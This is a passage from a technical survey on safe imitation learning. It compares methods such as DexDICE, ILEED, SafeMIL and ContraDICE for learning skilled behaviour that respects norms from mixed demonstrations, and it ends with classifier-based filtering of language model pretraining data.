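The learner now looks for the best distribution $d$, written as a correction $w = d/d_{\text{all}}$ to the unlabelled data. Two constraints apply. All of $d$ must lie on accepted pairs, and $d$ must describe a possible journey, since a car can't spend time on a street without having started there or driven into it. A *Lagrange multiplier* turns a constraint into a price for breaking it. DexDICE uses one multiplier $\lambda$ for the accepted region and one multiplier $\nu(s)$ for each state. For fixed prices, the best correction has a closed form:

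$$w^*(s,a) = \exp\bigl(A(s,a)-1\bigr), \quad A(s,a) = \log r_{\text{skill}}(s,a) + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}_{\text{safe}}(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')] - \nu(s).$$

The first term favours what the skilled driver does. The second adds $\lambda$ to accepted pairs, since $\mathbb{1}_{\text{safe}}$ is 1 for those and 0 for all others. The last two terms compare the value of the next state $s'$ with that of the current state, which lowers the weight of a lawful turn into a street from which the skilled driver's only way onward is illegal.

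Training finds the prices by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{d_{\text{all}}}\bigl[w^*(s,a)\bigr] + (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\bigl[\nu(s_0)\bigr] - \lambda,$$

where $s_0$ is a starting state. This is a convex problem, so it has no misleading local minima in $\nu$ and $\lambda$ themselves, though neural networks can reintroduce them.

In the three-road example, the shortcut's share under a penalty of $\lambda$ is $0.6/(0.6+0.4e^\lambda)$. This is 60% at $\lambda = 0$, 17% at $\lambda = 2$ and 1% at $\lambda = 5$. The share never reaches zero for any finite $\lambda$, although training keeps raising $\lambda$ as long as any weight remains outside the accepted region.

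The final step is *weighted behavioural cloning*, which minimises $-\mathbb{E}_{d_{\text{all}}}[w^*(s,a)\log\pi(a\mid s)]$. This is the ordinary cloning loss, except that each recorded action is weighted by its correction $w^*(s,a)$. The policy learns most from actions that are typical of the skilled driver and acceptable by the safe driver's standard, including any such actions in the unlabelled recordings.

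### Limiting where the learner goes or how often

The distinction between the two kinds of limit comes from *offline reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns from a fixed dataset and has to avoid actions the dataset doesn't cover. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that staying close to a weak demonstrator caps performance. If a policy's divergence from the demonstrator is at most $2\epsilon$, its total reward can exceed the demonstrator's by no more than $2R_{\max}\sqrt{\epsilon}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest one-step reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

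This bound is loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, no policy can earn more than $100R_{\max}$ in total, so the bound only excludes something when $\epsilon$ is below about 0.000025. It proves that a cap exists, but the three-road example and a gridworld that Seo and colleagues solved exactly are better evidence that the cap matters in practice. Across 50 random layouts of the gridworld, the support constraint kept return high and cost low however poor the safe demonstrator was, while matching lost return as the safe demonstrator got worse.

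A support constraint can also be understood as closeness to a reweighted version of the demonstrator's original behaviour, as *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (2022) describes it. Reweighting can change the safe driver's 10% and 90% to 87.5% and 12.5%, but it can't give a positive probability to an action the safe driver never takes.

Matching can give the safe driver a small weight, but it then relies on the learner estimating the safe driver's probability of taking the shortcut as exactly zero. With that estimate and $\alpha = 0.1$, the value used in the benchmark below, the short legal road gets 83% of trips, nearly as much as under the support constraint. If the estimate is 0.1% instead, matching at the same $\alpha$ sends the car down the shortcut on almost half of all trips. The support constraint still excludes the shortcut if its threshold is above 0.1%.

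The support constraint is fragile in another way. Suppose the safe driver really does take the shortcut on 2% of trips. With $\kappa = 0.01$, the shortcut passes the threshold. The constraint ignores how often the safe driver takes a route once it passes, so the car takes the shortcut on 60% of trips, like the skilled driver. With equal-weight matching, the car would take it on 22%. The failure seems less abrupt in practice. On one simulated task with 200 safe demonstrations, DexDICE's cost stayed low when Seo and colleagues replaced a moderate share of them with unsafe ones.

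The main difficulty is estimating the support, as Mao and colleagues also note. They call the support constraint the least restrictive of the usual constraints, but propose accepting any action within a small distance of a recorded one, which needs no model of the demonstrator. This could be risky for norms with sharp thresholds, since 49 km/h and 51 km/h are close together and only one of them may be legal.

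### What the safety theorem covers

Seo and colleagues prove that an ideal version of their policy never enters the *unsafe region*, which they define as the state-action pairs that occur in the unlabelled data but never in the safe demonstrator's behaviour. The result holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$\kappa > \kappa_0 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of safe state-action pairs used to set the threshold, and $\kappa_0$ is the share of safe behaviour that even a perfect discriminator would give a low score.

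The proof starts from the fact that a perfect discriminator outputs zero throughout the unsafe region, because the safe demonstrator never goes there. If the trained discriminator is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ anywhere, its scores in that region are at most $\varepsilon$. The theorem also assumes that a perfect discriminator would score all but a fraction $\kappa_0$ of safe behaviour above a margin $\mu > 2\varepsilon$. The trained discriminator then scores the same behaviour above $\mu - \varepsilon$, which is more than $\varepsilon$. Rejecting slightly more than the fraction $\kappa_0$ therefore puts the threshold above $\varepsilon$ and excludes the whole unsafe region. The square root allows for sampling error.

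These conditions are hard to meet. For a 95% guarantee with the default $\kappa = 0.01$, the formula requires more than 18,000 independent pairs even if $\kappa_0$ is zero. Ten recordings of 1,000 steps each supply only 10,000 pairs, and successive steps of one drive are far from independent. The discriminator must also be accurate everywhere, but on eleven tasks its score for separating safe behaviour from the rest ranged from 0.64 to 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

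The theorem shows that the policy is safe in the world only under the further assumption that the safe recordings contain no violations. In the benchmark, a recording counts as safe if its total cost stays under a limit of 20, 40 or 80, so it may well contain violations. The benchmark results are therefore evidence about the algorithm but do not test the theorem.

The trained policy also differs from the ideal one. Weighted cloning produces a Gaussian policy, a bell curve over steering and acceleration that gives every action some probability. On six simulated tasks, the trained policies left the estimated support on 14.88% of steps, and on one of the tasks, a running robot called HalfCheetah, they left it on 38%. But average cost stayed within the limit on all six, so many of those actions must have been harmless.

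Seo and colleagues reduce the gap with a filter that checks each proposed action and nudges it until the safe discriminator accepts it. The filter lowered the share of steps outside the support to 0.88% and the average cost from 0.450 to 0.357 of the limit, but it also lowered the normalised return from 0.650 to 0.623. It cannot close the gap completely, because some states may have no acceptable action.

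### Results in simulation and on a robot

The main test covers 38 simulated tasks from Safety Gymnasium, Bullet Safety Gym and MetaDrive. In the first two, robots run or navigate. Each method received ten skilled demonstrations, ten safe ones and the whole unlabelled dataset. A demonstration counted as skilled if its return exceeded that of 90% of the safe ones, however unsafe it was.

DexDICE met the cost limit on 31 tasks, and on 19 of those it had the highest return, counting ties, among the methods that met the limit. The table compares it with four of the nine other methods tested. DemoDICE is the distribution-matching method from the example, with $\alpha = 0.1$. Its S variant learns its policy from the safe recordings alone, and its U variant from the unlabelled collection. TraC is a safe reinforcement learning method that normally uses true rewards and costs, but here it used labels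 predicted by the same discriminators.

| Method | Safety Gymnasium, limit met (of 21) | Bullet Safety Gym, limit met (of 8) | MetaDrive, limit met (of 9) | Limit met in all (of 38) | Best safe method (of 38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the skilled set | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| DemoDICE-U | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 5 |
| DemoDICE-S | 18 | 5 | 9 | 32 | 9 |
| TraC, guessed labels | 14 | 6 | 9 | 29 | 9 |
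| DexDICE | 17 | 7 | 7 | 31 | 19 |

DemoDICE-S met the limit on all nine driving tasks, and on one more task overall than DexDICE. Its average return on the driving tasks was 0.33, against 0.50 for DexDICE, so DexDICE's advantage is better performance at a similar level of safety. DemoDICE-U had a poor safety record, as one would expect from matching when the estimated probabilities are never exactly zero.

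The choice of $\kappa$ accounts for most of DexDICE's failures. When Seo and colleagues picked the best of six values for each task, DexDICE met the limit on 36 of 38 tasks. But they picked these values using measured returns and costs, which a designer without a cost function could not do. Methods with access to the true costs could also be safer. FISOR, which uses true rewards and costs to learn which states are still safe to enter, met the limit on 34 tasks, though its returns were noticeably lower.

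The method for estimating the support also affects the cost. On one navigation task, four standard ways of detecting unfamiliar data produced costs between 2.8 and 4.8 times the limit, while the discriminator trained against unlabelled data produced a cost of 0.27 times the limit in the same algorithm.

On the real wheeled robot, the norm was to keep the robot's sensors at least 65 cm from any obstacle. DexDICE reached the goal in all ten trials without violating the norm, taking 16.9 seconds on average, compared with 36.0 for the policy cloned from the careful runs. DemoDICE-U was slightly faster at 15.9 seconds and violated the norm on only 0.69% of steps, but it missed the goal twice. Two failures in ten could easily be chance. The time difference between DexDICE and the cloned policy is much larger, and it supports the central claim that a learner can learn a limit from slow demonstrations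 without learning to be slow. However, this norm is about as easy to read from the recorded state as a norm can be.

### When the two drivers have too little in common

A useful solution requires a policy that uses only state-action pairs in both demonstrators' supports. This *overlap condition* can hold even if no demonstrated trip is both fast and lawful throughout, because the policy can combine lawful stretches from the fast driver's different trips, as long as they connect.

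If the skilled driver always took the shortcut, removing it would leave no behaviour to copy. Every permitted policy would have an infinite divergence from the skilled driver, so the objective could not rank them. A different measure of distance would still select some safe policy, but that policy would reflect little of the skilled driver's behaviour.

DexDICE can fail even when the skilled and safe demonstrations still overlap. Seo and colleagues varied the demonstrations on six tasks. DexDICE struggled with only two safe demonstrations, which were too few to estimate the support. In another test, it had 20 skilled demonstrations and coped until only one of them (5%) was also safe, when it exceeded the cost limit. An ideal method should fail by performing badly rather than by breaking the norm.

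The benchmark fits this pattern only partly. In its full sets of skilled recordings, the share that also met the cost limit ranged from 3% to 52%. The two tasks on which no setting of $\kappa$ kept DexDICE within the limit had shares of 4% and 6%, but on the task with 3%, DexDICE's cost was about a quarter of the limit. There may be plenty of overlap even when few recordings are safe, since one violation near the end can put an otherwise lawful trip over the limit.

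The overlap condition can also reduce the need for new data. If a city lowers its speed limits, the engineer needs new recordings only from the lawful driver, because the fast driver's recordings remain usable wherever they comply with the new limits.

### Whether the limit amounts to a value

In the three-road example, the car could save time by breaking a norm but doesn't. If values are measured by choices under conflict, as they are here, the car has learned something from the safe driver. But the limit applies to the safe driver's habits as well as their norms. If the safe driver never enters a roundabout above 15 km/h, the car isn't allowed to either, even where 25 km/h is lawful and the fast driver manages it every day.

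The car can therefore learn only those skills that the safe driver shows at least occasionally. The trusted drivers can be weak on average, but together they must show a wide range of behavior. Ten lawful drivers with different strengths allow the car to do more than a single driver would, because an action is allowed if any one of them sometimes takes it.

The limit also depends on what the recordings include. If the recorded state leaves out the colour of the light, the lawful driver appears to stop sometimes and drive on at other times in the same situation. Both actions are then in the support, so the learner follows the fast driver's habit.

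The limit gives no sensible guidance in situations the safe driver never met. Read literally, it forbids every action there, including standing still. In practice, the discriminator still scores actions by how closely they resemble the recordings. If a police officer waves traffic through a red light, the car will probably stay where it is, because the recordings contain many stops at red lights and none of the driver going through one. A person who understood why cars stop at red lights would go.

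*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) tries to extend safe behaviour beyond the demonstrated states. Its learner estimates how likely each state is to belong to the demonstrations and learns to steer back towards the likely ones. This could help a car that has drifted out of its lane. It helps less with the car facing the police officer, because the method still judges how safe a state is by how familiar it is.

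#### Inferring the rule itself

Another approach is to infer the constraint and apply it to new situations. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, look for a constraint that forbids highly rewarding behaviour the expert could have chosen but did not. They report that such methods tend to forbid everything the expert did not do, and they reduce this problem by using demonstrations of several tasks that share one constraint. For example, a driver's trips across a city for many purposes are better evidence of which roads are off limits than trips for a single purpose.

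*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses only safe recordings. Its method learns from them how actions change the state, then generates nearby, higher-reward variations of the demonstrations. It assumes the expert would have chosen these variations if they were allowed, so it treats them as evidence of what the constraint forbids. By contrast, *SafeMIL* (2025) needs a few recordings marked as bad.

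This inference assumes that the expert was locally optimal, meaning that no small lawful change in behavior would have earned more reward. Because the lawful driver usually hesitates before entering a roundabout, the method would tend to classify entering without hesitation as forbidden. DexDICE does not make this assumption, and might accept brisk entry after seeing a single example among many slow ones.

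Even with a competent expert, the inferred rule depends on the expert's vehicle. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that constraint learning recovers the states from which failure has become inevitable, rather than the failure itself. A car at 50 km/h that can brake at 4 metres per second squared needs 24 metres to stop. A learner that watches it would infer that driving at that speed within 24 metres of a red light is forbidden. This rule is too strict for a car with brakes twice as strong, which needs only 12 metres. A loaded van with brakes half as strong needs 48 metres, so it could obey the rule and still be too close to stop in time.

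Some rules also fit the recordings equally well. Kim and colleagues observe that it is unclear how to choose between two constraints that differ only in states the expert never visits. Suppose all the lawful driver's recordings come from busy daytime streets. Both "stop at red lights" and "stop at red lights when somebody might see" would fit them perfectly. More daytime recordings would not help to choose between these rules, but one recording of the driver waiting at a red light at an empty junction at night would be evidence against the second.

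## Learning when demonstrators are unlabelled or only the bad ones are marked

DexDICE needs someone to sort the recordings into skilled and safe before training starts. A company that collects trips from thousands of cars may know only which driver made each trip, or may also have records of traffic fines for a few drivers. Other methods work with this weaker information, but each relies on an assumption about how the drivers differ.

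### Estimating who is good at what

ILEED, the method that Beliaev and colleagues published in 2022, needs only the identity of the person behind each recording. It assumes that there is one best policy $\pi^*$ and that every demonstrator follows a diluted version of it. With a finite set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, demonstrator $i$ acts according to

$$\pi_i(a\mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a\mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|\mathcal{A}|}, \qquad \rho_i(s) = \sigma\bigl(f(s)\cdot\omega_i\bigr).$$

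$\rho_i(s)$ is demonstrator $i$'s expertise in state $s$. The demonstrator follows the best policy when it is 1 and picks actions at random when it is 0. The vector $f(s)$ describes which skills the state requires, $\omega_i$ describes how good the demonstrator is at each, and $\sigma$ turns the match between them into a number between 0 and 1.

Training adjusts $\pi^*$, $f$ and $\omega$ together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. A demonstrator whose actions fit the current estimate of $\pi^*$ gets a higher expertise score, and their actions then influence the next estimate more. If every score were fixed at 1, the method would be ordinary behavioural cloning.

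ILEED beat the competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, with rewards 7% higher on average and up to 60% higher. In one simulated task with moving obstacles, where nine of ten demonstrators acted almost at random, ILEED earned a reward of 0.91, against 0.18 for cloning. When human operators steered a robot arm to place a nut on a rod, ILEED's success rate averaged 66.4% over seven mixtures of better and worse operators, against 61.6% for the strongest form of cloning. ILEED can also combine specialists' skills. When three demonstrators had each mastered a different task and acted almost at random on the other two, ILEED scored 0.70 and the best demonstrator scored 0.44.

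The assumption that mistakes are random is unrealistic, since a poor driver brakes late or hesitates but does not turn the wheel at random. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, instead assume that all demonstrators share two policies, one good and one bad, and differ only in the fraction $\alpha_i$ of their recorded actions that comes from the good one. Their method, LEOS-IL, trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each state-action pair. A pair attributed to demonstrators with a high $\alpha_i$ is probably good, so the method uses the predictions to score every pair, then uses the scores to update its estimates of $\alpha_i$. The learner then practises in a simulator with the score as its reward.

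Pan and colleagues tested this on four simulated robots, with six demonstrators whose share of good actions ranged from 10% to 90%. On the four-legged Ant, LEOS-IL scored 6,085, ILEED 1,428 and cloning 1,342. ILEED did worse than cloning on two of the four robots. LEOS-IL practised in the simulator and ILEED did not. This accounts for some of the gap between them but probably not most of it, because GAIL, an older method that also practised in the simulator, scored only 1,387 on the Ant.

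The recordings do not show which of the two policies is the good one, so the scores sometimes come out inverted, with the worst behaviour ranked highest. Pan and colleagues therefore ask an expert to check five scored pairs, and they reverse all the scores if most of the five are wrong. Checking one pair worked about as well as checking five. The inversion is a mild case of the sign ambiguity in the planner and reward theorem, and one answer from the expert resolves it because the model allows only two possibilities.

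### When the best performers share a violation

The main experiments in both works vary the demonstrators' competence but do not examine their conduct. Any prediction about what happens when the best performers all break the same norm therefore comes from the models' equations, not from measured results.

Suppose the fast driver and the lawful driver have equal numbers of recordings, and in ordinary situations with two options the fast driver picks the better one 95% of the time and the lawful driver 60%. In ILEED's formula, their expertise is then 0.9 and 0.2. Red lights are a small part of the recordings, so they hardly affect these estimates. At a clear red light, the fast driver goes 80% of the time and the lawful driver always stops.

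If each driver has a single expertise score for all situations, as in most of Beliaev and colleagues' experiments, the model looks for the probability $q$ of going that maximises

$$0.8\log(0.9q+0.05) + 0.2\log(0.95-0.9q) + \log(0.6-0.2q).$$

The first two terms come from the fast driver and the last from the lawful one. The maximum is at $q \approx 0.72$. Cloning the pooled recordings would have given $q = 0.4$, so estimating expertise makes the car jump the light nearly twice as often. The model has learned from ordinary driving that the lawful driver is often wrong, so it gives less weight to that driver's stops at red lights.

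Expertise scores that vary with the situation could help by letting the model rate the lawful driver as an expert at red lights and a beginner elsewhere, but they would also let it rate the fast driver as the expert at red lights. In ILEED the least skilled demonstrator acts at random, so under either explanation the model has to treat the other side's behaviour as coin flips. With one lawful driver and up to three fast ones, the recordings are more probable if stopping is correct, because the lawful driver is more consistent. With four fast drivers, they are more probable if going is correct, and two would be enough if the fast drivers jumped the light every time. The result depends on how many drivers are on each side and how consistent they are, not on the law.

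LEOS-IL would probably make the same mistake. It scores all behaviour on one scale, and smooth cornering and jumping a red light at a clear junction are both typical of the fast drivers, so both score highly. The expert's check doesn't separate them. If the checked pairs show ordinary driving, the expert confirms the scores and jumping the light keeps its high score. If most of them show red lights, the expert rejects the scores and the method reverses them, so timid braking counts as good along with stopping at the light. To separate skill from conduct, LEOS-IL would need a second scale for conduct, with its own labels.

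### Learning from a few marked violations

Fines, accident reports and complaints often provide labels for conduct. The learner then has a small set of trips marked as violations and a large unlabelled pool. The marked trips usually come from people who perform well, so most of the behaviour in them is harmless and some is skilful. The learner has to work out which behaviour caused each trip to be marked.

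SafeDICE, which Youngsoo Jang and colleagues published in 2023, works by subtraction. If a share $\alpha$ of the pool consists of violating trips like the marked ones, the distribution of the remaining behaviour is

$$d_{\text{rest}} = \frac{d_{\text{all}} - \alpha\, d_{\text{marked}}}{1-\alpha}.$$

A classifier estimates the ratio of marked to unlabelled behaviour, and the method uses this ratio to weight the pool when cloning it. In the three-road example, 40% of the pool's trips take the illegal shortcut. Suppose every marked trip takes it too. With $\alpha = 0.4$, subtraction removes the shortcut and leaves 42% of trips on the short road and 58% on the long one. If the designers set $\alpha$ to 0.2, 25% of trips still take the shortcut.

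In *UNIQ*, Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024) instead train a policy to differ as much as possible from the marked behaviour. Their algorithm learns a reward that is low on marked behaviour and high elsewhere, then clones the pool with more weight on actions that lead to high reward. They tested it on navigation tasks in which a simulated robot has to avoid hazards. In one set of tests, the pool held 400 safe trips and 1,600 violating ones. On a button-pressing task, UNIQ cut the cost from plain cloning's 118.7 to 19.1, while SafeDICE reached only 114.6. But UNIQ's return also fell, from 29.2 to 10.3. On a goal-reaching task, where safe and violating trips earned similar returns, the cost fell from 48.8 to 27.1 and the return only from 27.1 to 23.4.

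Hoang and colleagues explain that avoiding the marked actions in the button tasks left no way to earn a high return. They also note that a marked trip may contain good actions, which their method does not try to recover. For example, a car trained to differ from speeding drivers in every respect would learn not to corner like them, even if they corner well.

#### Comparing marked trips with the pool

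*SafeMIL* (2025) tries to locate the violation within the trip. It learns a cost $\hat c(s,a)$ between 0 and 1 for every state-action pair, but it never receives a label for a single pair. Training draws two bags of $K$ trips, one from the marked set and one from the pool, and computes for each bag

$$\text{Score}(B) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\tau\in B}\sum_t \gamma^t\, \hat c(s_t,a_t).$$

It then adjusts $\hat c$ so that the marked bag scores higher. If smooth cornering is equally common in both bags, raising its cost does not help distinguish them. Jumping red lights is more common in the marked bag, so its cost goes up.

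Bags are useful because a single trip from the pool may be a violation too. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the pool is lawful, a bag of $K$ trips contains at least one lawful trip with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^K$. The experiments use bags of 128 trips, so this probability is over 99.8% even if only 5% of the pool is lawful. Finally, the method clones the pool, giving each trip a weight that shrinks exponentially with its estimated total cost.

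The tests used 50 marked trips and 200 unlabelled ones on each of six tasks. In three tasks a simulated robot had to run or swim under a speed limit, and in the other three it had to move around hazards or boundaries. The table shows how far each method's cost per episode exceeded that of a reference policy trained with the true rewards and costs. Return is relative to the same policy, which scores 1. T-REX, as used here, learns a reward by ranking every unlabelled trip above every marked one.

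| Task | Cloning the pool | SafeDICE | T-REX | SafeMIL | Return, cloning | Return, SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, speed limit | 14.7 | 6.9 | 9.3 | 1.2 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 89.8 | 142.6 | 60.4 | 10.2 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ant, speed limit | 38.5 | 41.0 | 25.7 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Circling within boundaries | 83.4 | 65.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 | 1.08 | 0.94 |
| Reaching goals | 10.3 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 5.6 | 1.70 | 1.46 |
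| Pressing buttons | −10.7 | −11.1 | −15.1 | −10.3 | 1.02 | 0.95 |

On the speed-limit tasks, SafeMIL removed most of the violations with little or no loss of return. Its results on the other tasks were mixed, as T-REX was far safer than SafeMIL at circling, and SafeMIL was no safer than cloning at pressing buttons. The reference policy was also weak on some tasks, since cloning earned 1.7 times the reference policy's return at reaching goals and had a lower safety cost at pressing buttons.

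The method can separate skill from the violation only if skill is equally common in the marked set and the pool. This was nearly true on the goal task, where violating trips returned 23.0 on average and lawful ones 22.7. On the Swimmer task, violating trips returned 210 and lawful ones 129. That difference presumably comes from the speeding itself, but in a city the drivers with the most fines may also be the best at cornering, and the learned cost would then penalise good cornering too.

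#### Penalising what leads to a violation

The same three researchers, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, drop SafeDICE's assumption that each trip in the pool is either safe or a serious violation. They allow every degree in between, and they use the learned cost differently. Their algorithm estimates $Q_c(s,a)$, the total cost that will follow from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and minimises

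$$-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\pi(a\mid s)\bigr] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q_c(s_0,\pi(s_0))\bigr].$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of a penalty, and $s_0$ is a starting state. The first term clones the whole pool, including the violators' trips, and the second pushes the policy away from actions that lead to violations later. The learner can therefore learn cornering from a trip in which the driver also ran a red light. This relies on the pool being skilful, because the learner gets its competence only from cloning.

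OSIL outperformed the best competing method on safety by a factor of nearly 2.8, averaged over the same six tasks. Its performance on the circling task declined gradually as the number of marked trips fell from 50 to 5, but it stayed ahead of the other methods. It also led when a fifth of the marked trips were ordinary trips marked by mistake.

Marking bad demonstrations can fail to separate values from skill when the marked demonstrators also lack skill. On two tasks, Burnwal and colleagues marked violating trips that had also performed badly, and none of the methods they tested learned a safe policy. There are many ways to perform badly, such as standing still or going in circles, so a few marked trips are not enough to identify the violation as the problem. To teach a car about red lights, an engineer should therefore mark trips by drivers who run them but otherwise drive well.

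#### Combining good examples with bad ones

Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, add a small set of good demonstrations. Their algorithm, ContraDICE, minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d_\pi\,\|\,d_{\text{good}}) - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d_\pi\,\|\,d_{\text{bad}}),$$

so it pulls the policy towards the good demonstrator and pushes it away from the bad one. Subtracting a divergence could make the problem very hard to optimise, but Hoang and colleagues prove that it remains convex as long as $\alpha \le 1$.

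With one good trip, ten bad ones and a large pool on each of 18 datasets, ContraDICE reached an average score of 94.1, where 100 is roughly expert level. The same algorithm without the bad trips scored 78.8. So bad examples can be very informative, but these tests don't show what happens when the bad demonstrator is a skilled rule-breaker, because the bad trips came from lower-quality data. On the eight locomotion datasets, for example, they came from random or half-trained policies.

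Suppose the safe driver in the three-road example is the good demonstrator and the skilled driver is the bad one. For a one-step choice and $\alpha = 0.5$, the best policy is proportional to $d_{\text{good}}^2/d_{\text{bad}}$. This policy never takes the shortcut, but it takes the short legal road on only 0.2% of trips. The algorithm avoids that road because the skilled driver likes it. DexDICE, which treats the skilled driver as a model of skill, would take it on 87.5% of trips.

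### Inferring a rule from what good drivers avoid

*Inverse constraint learning*, the approach of Kim and colleagues, needs no bad examples, because it infers a rule from the gains that people passed up by obeying it. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) describes an early version for robots. The algorithm generates trips that obey every known restriction, such as the laws of motion, and would have served the demonstrator's goal better. If the demonstrator was close to optimal, each of these trips must break some unknown rule. The algorithm then searches for a forbidden region that every generated trip enters and no demonstrated trip does.

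Many different forbidden regions can usually explain the same behaviour. Suppose a lawful driver takes a long road to the office although a quicker route runs along streets X, Y and Z. A ban on any one, any two or all three of those streets would explain the detour, so there are seven possible rules. The size of the penalty is also unknown. If the quicker route saves five minutes, any penalty equivalent to more than five minutes would lead to the same detour.

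Trips with other purposes narrow this down. If the driver uses X on the way to a school, only three rules remain: a ban on Y, on Z or on both. If the driver also uses Z to reach a hospital, the banned street must be Y. And if Y would have saved half an hour on some other trip, the penalty for using it must outweigh that saving. Kim and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot that should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Demonstrations of different tasks narrow down the rule only if it is the same for every task. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kim and colleagues' approach also needs the reward for each task and a class of possible constraints to search.

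David Lindner and colleagues avoid choosing between rules. Let $\phi(\pi)$ list how often a policy does various things, such as driving on each street or passing each red light. Suppose the unknown cost is a weighted sum $w\cdot\phi(\pi)$, and every demonstrator stays within the limit $b$. Any weighted average of the demonstrators, with weights $\lambda_i$ that are not negative and sum to 1, then does so too:

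$$w\cdot\sum_i\lambda_i\,\phi(\pi_i) = \sum_i\lambda_i\; w\cdot\phi(\pi_i) \le b.$$

The learner can pursue a new goal with any policy whose frequencies match such an average. Such a policy is safe for every choice of $w$ and $b$ that fits the demonstrations, and nobody has to know what the demonstrators wanted. But every other policy counts as unsafe, even one that takes a harmless street no demonstrator used. The survey calls this a pessimistic constraint, as opposed to the minimal one that would explain the demonstrations.

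### What each method asks of people

| Approach | What people supply | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| ILEED | The name behind each recording | Mistakes are random, and the best performers behave well |
| LEOS-IL | Names, at least one checked action and a simulator | Good and bad behaviour lie on a single scale |
| SafeMIL and OSIL | Some marked violations and a large pool | The pool is as skilled as the marked trips but breaks the norm less often |
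| ContraDICE | A few good trips, a few bad ones and a large pool | The bad demonstrators do little worth copying |
| Inverse constraint learning with known goals | Lawful trips for several tasks, and the goal of each | The lawful drivers pursue their goals competently |
| Weighted averages of demonstrators | Lawful trips for several tasks | All demonstrators obey the same limits |

Estimating expertise takes the least work, but the labels it uses contain no information about conduct. Marking violations adds that information and takes little skill, since a passenger who could never drive the route can still report that the driver ran a red light. Supplying lawful trips is harder because someone has to drive them, and drive them well if the learner is to infer a rule from what the driver avoided.

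Lawful trips, however, can exclude violations that nobody thought to list, whereas marks cover only what people noticed and objected to. Burnwal and colleagues warn that their method may not avoid kinds of violation missing from the marked set, and can absorb the biases of the people who choose the examples. If the marks come from traffic cameras, the marked trips will all show drivers running red lights at junctions with cameras. The same drivers' violations at other junctions stay in the pool as ordinary behaviour, so the car may learn to stop only where there is a camera.

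## Filtering norm-violating text out of language model training

Pretraining text has no record of fines or complaints to identify norm-violating demonstrators, so developers who want to exclude them have to find them automatically. They train a *classifier*, usually a small model, to score each piece of text for whatever they want to exclude, and they remove text that scores above a threshold. An engineer filtering the fast driver's recordings could delete every trip that includes a red-light violation, or only the seconds when the car runs the light.

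### Scores, thresholds and mistakes

A filter adds a switch $m_t$ for each token to the pretraining loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t\,\log P_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t}), \qquad m_t = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c_t < \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $c_t$ is the classifier's score and $\tau$ is the threshold. A *document filter* gives all the tokens in a document the same score and usually deletes flagged documents before training. A *token filter* scores each token separately. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested two versions of the token filter. With *loss masking*, the model still reads the flagged tokens as context but does not learn to predict them. *Removal* also leaves the flagged tokens out of the loss, and replaces them with a placeholder in the context. Masking keeps sentences coherent, but the model can still learn something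 about the flagged tokens by using them to predict what follows.

Suppose a corpus has a million documents of equal length, and 2% of them violate some norm. The table shows the same classifier at two thresholds.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Violating documents removed | 18,000 (90%) | 19,600 (98%) |
| Harmless documents removed | 29,400 (3%) | 147,000 (15%) |
| Violating documents left | 2,000 | 400 |
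| Violating share of what is left | 0.21% | 0.05% |

Even at the higher threshold, 62% of the removed documents are harmless, because harmless documents are so much more common than violations. The classifier will tend to wrongly remove documents that resemble violations, such as court reports on fraud or a nurse's guide to overdoses, so the filter removes knowledge from areas where a model needs to be careful. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, the 2,000 missed documents would correspond to about 12 billion tokens.

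Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, found that it is also hard to tell which classifier is best. They wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data of Anthropic's models. They had no labelled documents to test classifiers on, so they asked a language model to write harmful and harmless ones. On these synthetic documents, a large model with written instructions beat a small fine-tuned model. But adding the large model as a second step made the filter worse, and a model pretrained on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

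Filtering with the small classifier alone worked better. It lowered the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Performance on ordinary chemistry and biology, code and prose did not drop significantly.

### Removing a capability or an example of conduct

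The weapons filter is meant to remove a capability. A model that doesn't know how to make a nerve agent can't explain it to anyone, whatever its values are. Developers may also filter text because it sets a bad example. They then want the model to behave differently, but may not mind if it keeps the knowledge. *Position* (2026), a paper on capability control, argues that developers should pursue it as a separate goal from alignment.

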